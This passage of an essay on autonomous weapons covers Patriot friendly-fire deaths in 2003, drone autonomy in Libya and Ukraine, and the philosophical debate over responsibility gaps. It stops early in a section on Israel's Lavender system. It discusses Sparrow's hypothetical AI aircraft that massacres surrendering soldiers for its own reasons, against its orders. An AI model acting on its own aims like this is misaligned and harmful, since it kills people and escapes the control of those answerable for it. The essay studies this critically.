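A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. The radar follows each object in the sky as a "track". A computer compares the object's flight profile with criteria that programmers have entered, and sorts it into a class such as aircraft or ballistic missile. The battery also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. According to MIT Technology Review, operators see the results as icons on a screen.

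In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). *Patriot Wars* reports that the Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the United States built in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are much easier to make.

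For this reason, the Army told crews in its 1984 guidance not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to take part in every step of intercepting them, so Patriot crews turned automatic mode on. Hawley recalls that the Army came home "very full of itself" about the Patriot and kept relying on automatic mode.

### Two aircraft in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired a missile, which killed the pilot and navigator.

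The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, traces the mistake to many small causes. The programmed criteria were very broad because they were meant to cover all the anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began to descend. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that the airmen did not know about, so it did not answer the encrypted query. The battery could not send the simpler unencrypted query because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was flying.

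The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry also counted the battery's "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the soldiers had no direct links to headquarters, not that a machine was acting alone. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

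After this, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. In Hawley's account, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He did not know, or had forgotten, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, turned on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

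US Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this account, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, each report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's public summary did not explain how so many people could confuse a plane with a much faster missile. Hawley, who had studied the inquiry documents, does explain it. If he is right, nobody meant to shoot at anything at that moment, and neither the officer nor the computer on the ground had picked out White's plane. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Central Command announced that it would discipline no one, which leaves open who, if anyone, was to blame.

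### What the inquiries blamed

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calls this 18% friendly-fire rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that there were few real targets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged.

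Under those conditions, many of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false. Suppose it never misses a real missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it will flag about four friendly aircraft along with the nine real missiles, so almost a third of its alarms will be false. A crew that trusts every alarm will shoot at friendly aircraft quite regularly.

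The Defense Science Board blamed the failure of IFF, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and the weak links between air-defence systems. It also criticised a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly planes. Hawley's explanation starts much earlier, with operational tests that had shown the Patriot misclassified tracks. Its developers did not fully fix the problem, and trainers did not prepare crews for it. The Army's own board criticised training by "rote drills" and found the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. This would apply to the Tornado case even though the crew that shot it down had a minute to decide against firing.

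In automatic mode, the Patriot is an agent in the thin sense. It takes in radar data, sorts the objects it tracks and launches missiles at some of them to protect an area, and it was already doing this in 1991. Harari's claim that no earlier technology made decisions is therefore false, unless applying rules that programmers wrote does not count as deciding. He would probably say it doesn't, and group the Patriot with the coffee machine he calls automatic but not AI.

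### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is closer to what Harari means by AI. It is a small four-rotor drone, made by the Turkish company STM, that dives at a target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using a camera and software trained to recognise objects. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, contrasts it with the Harpy in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) because the Kargu-2 was designed for use against people.

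The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described how forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops in 2020. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It added that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. Several publications took this to mean that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time.

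The panel's words don't establish that. The "or" leaves open which weapons hit whom, and a weapon that can attack without a data link may still have had one. The phrase "significant casualties" in the panel's next paragraph appears to refer to Haftar's air-defence systems, not to the retreating men. Howitzers and rockets were also used in the offensive. Aviation Week's *UN* traced the claim to a footnote citing a single confidential source, but that footnote is attached to a sentence about electronic jamming, so the panel's evidence for autonomous attacks is unclear.

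A Turkish official denied that such attacks were possible, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, and STM's chief executive told the public, according to the EurAsian Times, that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack. Both had obvious reasons to say so. In 2026 the same chief executive said in an STM announcement that a swarm of 20 Kargu drones had destroyed targets fully autonomously in a military exercise. This makes the capability more credible but is little evidence of what happened in Libya in 2020. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not somebody is controlling it.

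### Drones in Ukraine

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so drones that can fly without that link have become fairly common in Ukraine. In most of them, AI only helps to hit a target that an operator has already chosen, so a human has still made the choice even if the link is lost. Two cases that became public in 2026 appear to go further.

The first is a 2024 test that New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made public. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, said that ten drones flew to the front near Chasiv Yar and entered a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked whatever they detected in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". There was no video feed. Piloted drones later found a couple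 of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), and the deaths were attributed to the autonomous drones.

This is weak evidence, because soldiers at the front die in many ways and the claim comes from a man who makes drones. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans its drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage of an attack, but officials have talked with defence companies about relaxing the rule.

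The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone flew towards a petrol station and crashed into a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian soldiers programmed in the approximate location, and that software then took over, recognised objects such as propane tanks and steered towards them. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators recovered an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software. They also retrieved in-flight pictures from drones that had failed to explode, and worked out which kinds of object the software had been trained to find.

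The investigators belong to one side in the war, but The New York Times photographed the module, and Nvidia agreed that it was its own. The head of air defence in Zaporizhzhia concluded that machines now make decisions to attack. By the investigators' account, though, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software chose only what to hit there. It seems to have aimed at tanks rather than people, and it missed.

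### A scale of weapon autonomy

These weapons can be ordered by how much people decide before using them. The positions of the Kargu-2 and the Zaporizhzhia drone in this order are based on what STM and the Ukrainian investigators say about them.

| Step | Example | What people settle beforehand | What they leave to the weapon | How they can predict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Landmine | The place and the trigger | Nothing except going off | Measure the load that sets it off |
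| Programmed classification | Harpy, Patriot | The area and the exact criteria | Finding objects that meet the criteria | Work out what else could meet them |
| Learned classification | Kargu-2, Zaporizhzhia drone | The area, the kinds of target and the training examples | Judging what counts as a target of that kind | Test it on many examples |
| Choice among goals or plans | None of these cases | A broad aim, such as cutting off fuel | Which targets to attack, in what order and how | Anticipate its plans |

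The weapon's behaviour gets harder to predict at each step. The British inquiry could see that the Tornado's descent met the Patriot's criteria and recommend narrower ones. A learned classifier contains no written definition of a propane tank to narrow, so its developers have to collect more pictures, train it again and test whether it has improved. It can also fail in stranger ways. Kallenborn cites a study in which changing a single pixel changed what a vision system recognised. The Harpy attacks radars, so it will ignore a child in the street, but a learned classifier might mistake the child for a soldier.

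Human control does not steadily rise or fall as these weapons become more complex. A mine is the simplest of them, and nobody can call it back. A Patriot crew had about a minute before firing and could still abort the missile in flight. After the second accident, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles during the invasion. A drone with learned classification may let its operator cancel an attack or may have no radio link at all, depending on how its owners set it up.

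When nobody can intervene during an attack, people can control the weapon only through limits they set beforehand. Nasu argues that commanders can meet their legal duties this way, for example by using such drones only where they expect no civilians. In 2021 the ICRC found that armies mostly used autonomous weapons under tight limits, against certain kinds of military object, for short periods and under close supervision. It was concerned about growing interest in using them in cities and with less supervision. If the investigators are right, the attack on Zaporizhzhia was this kind of use.

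### A difference in kind or of degree?

Harari's best defence is the shift from programmed to learned classification. People wrote the Patriot's criteria, so one can still say that it carried out their earlier decision, badly. The drone's software learned to recognise propane tanks from examples its developers supplied, and nobody wrote down what makes a patch of pixels a propane tank. The investigators could discover which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack, but that list doesn't give the rule it uses to tell a propane tank from a water heater. If it attacks a water heater, nobody specified that behaviour, even by mistake.

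I think this is a difference in kind only in where the rule comes from. It makes less difference to what people can foresee. Whoever wrote the Patriot's criteria did not foresee that they would fit a Tornado coming home to land. But Hawley had warned of the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and one of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. He knew what sort of accident to expect, though not which aircraft it would involve. Developers can know as much about a learned classifier if they test it honestly under realistic conditions. The ICRC expects machine learning to "exacerbate" the difficulty of anticipating a weapon's effects, which is a difference of degree.

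Learned classification also leaves people to set the weapon's goal. A drone that attacks whatever it classifies as a propane tank has more latitude than a mine in identifying objects, but it does not choose whether to attack fuel supplies or which side to fight for. Vortigern's mercenaries were dangerous because they changed sides. That comparison would not begin to fit a weapon until it reached at least the fourth step, and even then the weapon might pursue its owner's aim by means the owner would never have approved.

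## Sparrow's robot aircraft: can it happen that nobody is responsible?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has reasons for the killing, though none that could justify it, and it has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to frighten other soldiers who were watching, or sought revenge for robots that the enemy had destroyed. Any human pilot who did this would be put on trial, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI does it.

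Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argues that nobody would be responsible, and that armies should therefore not use such aircraft. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow's aircraft goes far beyond the Patriot or the drones in Ukraine, because it chooses among plans and has something like motives. The example shows what might follow if AI systems became agents in a much stronger sense than Harari's definition requires.

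### Ruling out the suspects

The argument proceeds by elimination:

1. An army can fight a just war only if somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. The officer who sends it out is not responsible either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. So it is wrong to send such weapons to war.

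The first premise belongs to *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that deals with conduct during the fighting. Sparrow defends it partly by appealing to respect. He writes that if nobody will answer for the decision to kill enemies, "we treat our enemy like vermin", and he holds that their families are entitled to learn who killed them and why. He also makes the practical argument that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if there is nobody to charge. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He includes anti-personnel mines among these because nobody decides which people they kill.

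The programmers have two defences. If they warned buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong people, the buyers took on that risk by using it. And a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, and Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons. An artillery officer knows that some shells will land in the wrong place and is responsible for the decision to fire. But the robot aircraft, unlike a shell, chooses its targets. The officer's orders influence its choices but don't determine them, so Sparrow argues that at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible for them.

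The last candidate is the aircraft itself, which could be responsible only if it could be punished. Sparrow considers docking its wages, confining it or destroying it. He thinks none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move people to pity it and to feel they owed it something if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this step, but anyone who wants to punish the aircraft still has to explain what it would lose.

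Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. The adults who send children to fight do not fully control them, because children make real decisions, but the children do not understand the morality of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. He concludes that there is a category between things that merely cause harm and people who are responsible for it. He thinks machines may soon enter this category but are unlikely to become responsible for the harm they cause.

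The comparison with child soldiers only partly helps Sparrow. When a militia hands rifles to ten-year-olds, people usually blame its leaders, and international law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15. Sparrow could reply that the leaders are to blame for recruiting the child, not for the particular killing. He would be right, and much of the later debate is about whether blame for the earlier decision is enough.

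Sparrow says that human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected armies to give it up. He thought this because combat would become too fast for people and enemies would attack the radio links between weapons and their operators. Jamming in Ukraine has since borne out the second prediction.

### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias had made a more general argument three years earlier in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. An operating manual passes this control from the manufacturer to the owner by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. The owner is responsible if they use the candle properly and burn the house down, but the manufacturer is responsible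 if the candle explodes.

Nobody can write a complete manual for a machine that changes its own rules in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns traffic patterns by trial and error and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average performance will approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had altered its own settings since leaving the factory. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and knocks over a small child. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some mistakes, so they are not ordinary defects.

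Programmers who wrote every line of a program could find and correct every error, but they cannot do that with a neural network. If the system keeps learning in use, tests show only how it behaved when it was tested. Matthias describes the programmer's role as changing from coder to "creator of software organisms".

The part of the argument about learning in use doesn't apply to the many AI models that stop learning when training ends. The makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone's software, for example, could have measured its error rate before the drone took off.

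One of Matthias's examples also points towards an answer to his argument. Researchers built a system to find lung cancer in biopsy images, for use where no experienced pathologist is available. They tuned it to miss very few cancers, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks the programmer is not to blame when a healthy patient gets a terrifying result. That seems right, but the programmer did decide to accept more false alarms, and had a good reason, so a patient who wanted to know why would have someone to ask.

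### Ten wrong strikes out of 500

An invented example shows how far this answer goes. Suppose an army has an autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target in 2% of strikes, and uses it 500 times. The expected number of wrong strikes is

500 × 0.02 = 10

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3.1, and the number of wrong strikes will fall between 4 and 16 in more than 95% of such campaigns. The chance of no wrong strikes is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000.

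Before any single strike, the commander can be 98% confident that the target is right. Nobody could have known that strike 312 would hit a farmer's lorry, but whoever plans all 500 strikes can confidently expect about ten to hit the wrong target.

Matthias rejects this way out in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, this does not guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the statistic does not show that anyone chose strike 312. But a person can be responsible for a risk without being certain how each case will turn out. A driver who regularly goes through red lights cannot predict which pedestrian she will hit, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

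The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks military commanders have enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for the risk they take in sending it out. He separates a particular outcome, such as the bombing of a specific lorry, from the broader outcome that the weapon may bomb some target or none. The commander controls only the broader outcome, by deciding whether to send the weapon out. In one of Himmelreich's examples, a killer has two captives and uses a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer is plainly responsible even though he does not control which captive dies.

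The killer wanted somebody to die, but a commander may not. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision to the families and perhaps apologise, but may deserve no blame. A person who knowingly takes a risk is answerable for it, but blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable.

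We can't tell from the 2% figure whether it was. If human crews would have misidentified 4% of the targets, the army could expect twenty wrong strikes without the weapon, and using it would prevent ten of them. If the crews would have misidentified only 1%, using the weapon would result in five more wrong strikes. The army might also have had the option of not attacking.

The example also leaves open who should be held responsible. If one commander orders all 500 strikes, that commander can foresee ten wrong ones. If 500 officers use the weapon once each, each takes a 2% risk, and only the officials who approved the weapon for the whole army can foresee the ten wrong strikes. Investigators looking for the person who pressed the button would be led away from the people who had the most control over the total.

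The army has to estimate the error rate from tests. Suppose it tested the weapon in clear weather, and smoke raises the rate to 8%. The expected number of errors is now forty, and blame for the extra thirty depends on whether anybody should have tested the weapon in smoke. Errors may also cluster, because every copy of the weapon has the same software. If the enemy repaints its lorries, ten errors could happen in one afternoon.

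Sparrow's aircraft is a harder case than this, because it recognised the soldiers correctly and killed them anyway. Himmelreich thinks his argument still holds, since any commander knows that a weapon may go wrong in some way. But that knowledge is too vague to support much blame. Accepting a 2% chance of a mistaken identification does not mean accepting a chance of revenge killings. Whether an officer should have thought of revenge killings depends on what earlier tests and missions had shown.

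### When superiors answer for subordinates

The law of war already holds some people responsible for crimes they did not commit themselves. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or punish the offenders.

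The second condition could apply to a commander in the invented example. Before the first strike, she may know only the test results. After a report of nine dead farmers in similar lorries, she has reason to know that the weapon kills farmers, and she should stop using it until somebody finds the cause.

But the doctrine assumes human subordinates. War crimes usually require intent or at least knowledge, and a weapon that is an agent only in the thin sense has neither. So if it kills a farmer by mistake, the commander may have no subordinate's crime to answer for. She also cannot punish the weapon, though she can ground it. And if it has no radio link, her effective control ends at launch. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of other doctrines that might fill the gap.

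A commander can be guilty even without this doctrine. If she sends out a weapon intending it to kill civilians, the crime is her own, no matter how the weapon selects among them. The difficult cases involve commanders who risk killing innocent people without wanting to.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries more about commanders' attitudes than about legal doctrine. He thinks the most pressing danger is that commanders, under pressure to decide faster than their adversaries, will use machines as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. If so, talk of a responsibility gap could itself do harm by giving them an excuse in advance.

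### Is the gap real?

Michael Robillard (2017) argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that the whole idea is confused. In his view, if a weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and people may be wronging it by switching it off or making it fight. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If they could not have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other equipment failure.

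Robillard compares the software to an office building full of workers. An organisation's procedures can produce a result that none of its members intended, and he sees no moral difference when the same procedures run on a computer. It makes sense to find out which procedure failed and who designed it, but people who believe that the machine's choices have nothing to do with humans have no motive to look.

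This is good advice for investigators, and it fits the Patriot, whose criteria people had written. But *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), Robillard's longer article, also says it is incoherent for a weapon to make genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. Young children make genuine decisions without that responsibility. The law makes a similar allowance for them, since, as Fourie points out, children are legal persons with rights but generally cannot sign contracts or answer for their acts as adults do. So Robillard's two options leave out the cases Sparrow was writing about. A reader's comment under Robillard's post makes a more practical objection. Even if somebody is always responsible in principle, so many people may have trained, approved and launched a learning weapon that nobody can work out each person's share.

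Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion. According to the philosopher John Danaher's paper *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that there is no gap if people are responsible, and also none if nobody is a fitting target of blame, because the demand for one is then illegitimate. In the abstract of *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard opposes both those who want to stop using such systems and those who try to bridge the gap. His argument would work well against somebody who wants to blame the weather, but it is less convincing for the surrendering soldiers. Their families have a good reason to demand an answer, because somebody built the aircraft and sent it to where the soldiers were.

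Peter Königs allows that responsibility gaps can exist but thinks they are rare and fairly harmless. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is clearly to blame because she took no care. The same goes for anyone who is reckless or malicious. So a gap can open only when everybody involved has acted with due care, and he challenges those who believe in gaps to say exactly when that happens.

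This also weakens the practical worry that nobody will have an incentive to prevent harm. People who act carelessly can still expect blame, punishment and claims for damages. In the invented example, those who skipped the test in smoke could not use the software's autonomy as an excuse.

Königs then disputes Sparrow's first premise. The usual rules of *jus in bello* require soldiers to attack only military targets, to keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means available. Having someone responsible for a weapon is neither necessary nor sufficient for its use to meet these rules. On respect, he notes that Sparrow (2016) accepts in *Robots and respect* that convention partly determines what expresses disrespect. An army could show respect in other ways, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and saving one life would matter more than any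 such gesture.

He is right that saving lives matters more, if the weapon does save them. But a monument does not tell the families who decided and why, which Sparrow says they are entitled to know.

Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that Königs cannot admit a responsibility gap and then deny that it is bad. Calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it is bad, just as calling something a calamity does. Champagne also thinks that Königs misunderstands autonomy. Königs wants engineers to foresee and limit what their machines do, but the makers of a truly autonomous machine would have no say in its particular acts, so it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. Champagne compares such weapons to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which the hero throws away after its cartoon bullets decide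 for themselves where to fly.

The point about words is fair, but Königs has already answered it by saying that if the term implies a problem, he would deny that such gaps exist. The more important disagreement is about the kind of machine involved. Champagne's argument requires a machine whose behaviour has no connection with how people made it, and he says that nobody has built one yet. He also concedes that training gives machines tendencies, so that an AI soldier would tend to pick correct targets. People can find out who trained a weapon, measure its tendencies, set limits and decide not to use it if it fails.

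Champagne's distinction between a machine that malfunctions and one that "unexpectedly functions" is more convincing. When a gun jams, nobody has made a wrong choice. Sparrow's aircraft commits a massacre while working as designed, by comparing options and acting on the result. Calling the massacre an accident like any other ignores that the aircraft selected it.

Other replies find the problem in the concept of responsibility itself. *Find the Gap* points out that people constantly act without full knowledge or control, and still hold each other responsible. If this lack were enough to create a gap, there would be gaps throughout human life. The paper justifies holding people responsible on the grounds that they become more responsible because others expect it of them. That is a reason to make demands of engineers and officers, who can learn from such demands. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility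 gaps and technology*, similarly find that the new disputes about machines rest on old ones about moral responsibility. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### Answering without being at fault

Even if nobody deserves blame for strike 312, somebody may still owe an answer. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener builds on a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would behave appallingly if he called it bad luck and drove on. Kiener thinks he owes it to the parents to explain what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it.

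Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they did their duty perfectly. The argument for it comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father promises to take his children to the beach and can't, his promise still requires him to take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. In the same way, a duty to prevent harm becomes a duty to do the next best thing once the harm has happened.

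Now suppose that the lorry drives itself. Engineers wrote its software, testers simulated unusual conditions, officials checked it against safety standards, designers chose how it alerts its user, and the user relied on it. Many of them may meet both of Kiener's conditions, so he sees an abundance of responsible people where others see a gap. This seems to describe most real systems better than Sparrow's claim that nobody is responsible. But if twenty people each owe a family part of an answer, the family can easily end up without any answer.

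An army could prevent a gap in responsibility by naming somebody beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high rank could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the weapons do. A junior officer in that role would only be a scapegoat. Kiener, in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, asks whether people can take responsibility for harm that has already happened by saying so. Accepting responsibility can certainly create a duty to explain, apologise or resign. It is less clear that it can make somebody blameworthy, since a general who offers to take the blame for a crime he could not have prevented isn't guilty of it.

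In a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms, Porter traces responsibility, in the sense of what an act shows about a person, to the people who decided to delegate the task to the system. In the invented example, the planners' decision to hand over 500 identifications, instead of fifty or none, shows how they weighed speed against the lives of farmers, even if the software made every identification.

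In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List argues that AI systems could themselves bear some responsibility under certain conditions, as companies can. He wants regulators to require that autonomous systems in high-stakes uses be moral agents, not merely intentional ones, with a liability arrangement as a backup. Replying to List in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Michael Da Silva objects that requiring moral agency is too onerous, given the technical difficulties. He adds that an agreement to transfer liability works only because there are already good rules for holding groups responsible, so AI would need no special rule. Nobody knows how to build a weapon that understands moral reasons, so in practice List's proposal would mean either banning autonomous weapons or relying on the liability arrangement.

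Liability can attach to things as well as people. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes its model from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. The rule exists because a ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that ships are conscious. The paper's hypothetical case is an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If the system harmed somebody, a court could seize its funds or software to compensate the victim without settling whether the system was to blame. This approach would do little for the families of the surrendering soldiers, since the army that owned the aircraft would be easy to find.

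### More than one thing can be missing

Even a full explanation and generous compensation may not satisfy people who want somebody punished. Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want retribution but there is no appropriate person to punish. According to Königs, Danaher fears that this would damage trust in the legal system, and doubts that negligence alone deserves retributive blame. If he is right about negligence, a retribution gap could exist even where somebody was careless and had to pay damages. Königs replies that courts can punish careless people to deter others, and that the law should not cater to a desire for revenge.

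In his later paper on tragic choices, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, because when every option is terrible, it can be a relief that no human has to carry the blame. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients might be glad to let a machine choose. An army planning ten wrong strikes would also be glad to escape blame, so it should not be allowed to decide alone when that relief is justified.

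The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, and Matthias mainly discussed the first. The last column applies all four to the invented campaign, with some further assumptions.

| Gap | What is missing | How it might look in the campaign of 500 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | Everyone took proper care before strike 312 |
| Moral accountability | People who understand and can explain their own part to others | The commander cannot tell a widow why the weapon took her husband's lorry for a target |
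| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | The defence ministry cannot justify the 2% limit to parliament because the supplier keeps its tests secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and act on them | Developers expect officers to catch errors, and officers expect developers to have removed them |

The distinction matters because each gap has a different remedy. The ministry could refuse to buy a weapon whose test results it may not publish, and the developers and officers could agree in writing on who checks what. Neither step requires settling what an agent is. Only the first gap might remain after everybody has done their job. Careful work on the other three would make it smaller, because a death that seems to be nobody's fault often turns out to be the fault of somebody who had not been told to check.

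### The dilemma for calling AI an agent

According to *Instrumental Robots*, most writers on the subject assume that current AI systems are minimal agents, which can act on their own to a significant degree but are not moral agents. This creates a dilemma for anyone who, like Harari, wants to draw an important conclusion from calling AI an agent.

If "agent" is meant only in its thin sense, calling a system an agent excuses nobody. The Patriot selected targets in automatic mode, and its designers, trainers and commanders still had to answer for how they had prepared it. Sparrow himself likens existing weapons to other long-range weapons that may go astray. If "agent" means a system that forms its own aims and acts on them in ways its owners cannot predict, the owners have less control over its particular acts. But that does not make it appropriate to blame the system instead. The more a system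 counts as an agent without being a moral agent, the wider the responsibility gap appears. Only a machine that understood moral reasons could close the gap by bearing responsibility itself, and Harari does not say that AI systems understand such reasons.

The gap is narrower than it appears, because people can foresee this dilemma before launch. An officer who does not know what an aircraft may decide to do with prisoners is aware of her ignorance. If she sends it out anyway, with no means of calling it back, its unpredictability is a reason to blame her for that decision. The families of the surrendering soldiers could then hold her responsible for taking an indefensible risk with the soldiers' lives, though still not for choosing to kill them.

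## Lavender in Gaza: when a human only approves

Sparrow accepted that human approval of every attack would keep somebody responsible, at least while armies kept up the practice. Whether it does depends on what the approver knows and has time to check. Most of the debate has been about Lavender, which Israel's military reportedly used in Gaza to rate how likely people were to belong to an armed group. Lavender is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends or ranks while a human formally decides, and it fires no weapons itself.

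### What the officers described

The account comes from Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published on 3 April 2024. Six intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham how they had used AI to find targets in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. They did not give their names, and Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said. By their account, the process went roughly like this:

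1. Developers gave Lavender data about people whom the military already believed to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. Lavender learned which features those people had in common.
3. It looked for the same features in almost everyone in Gaza and gave each person a score from 1 to 100.
4. Commanders set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets.
5. An officer approved or rejected each name.
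6. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when an approved target came home.

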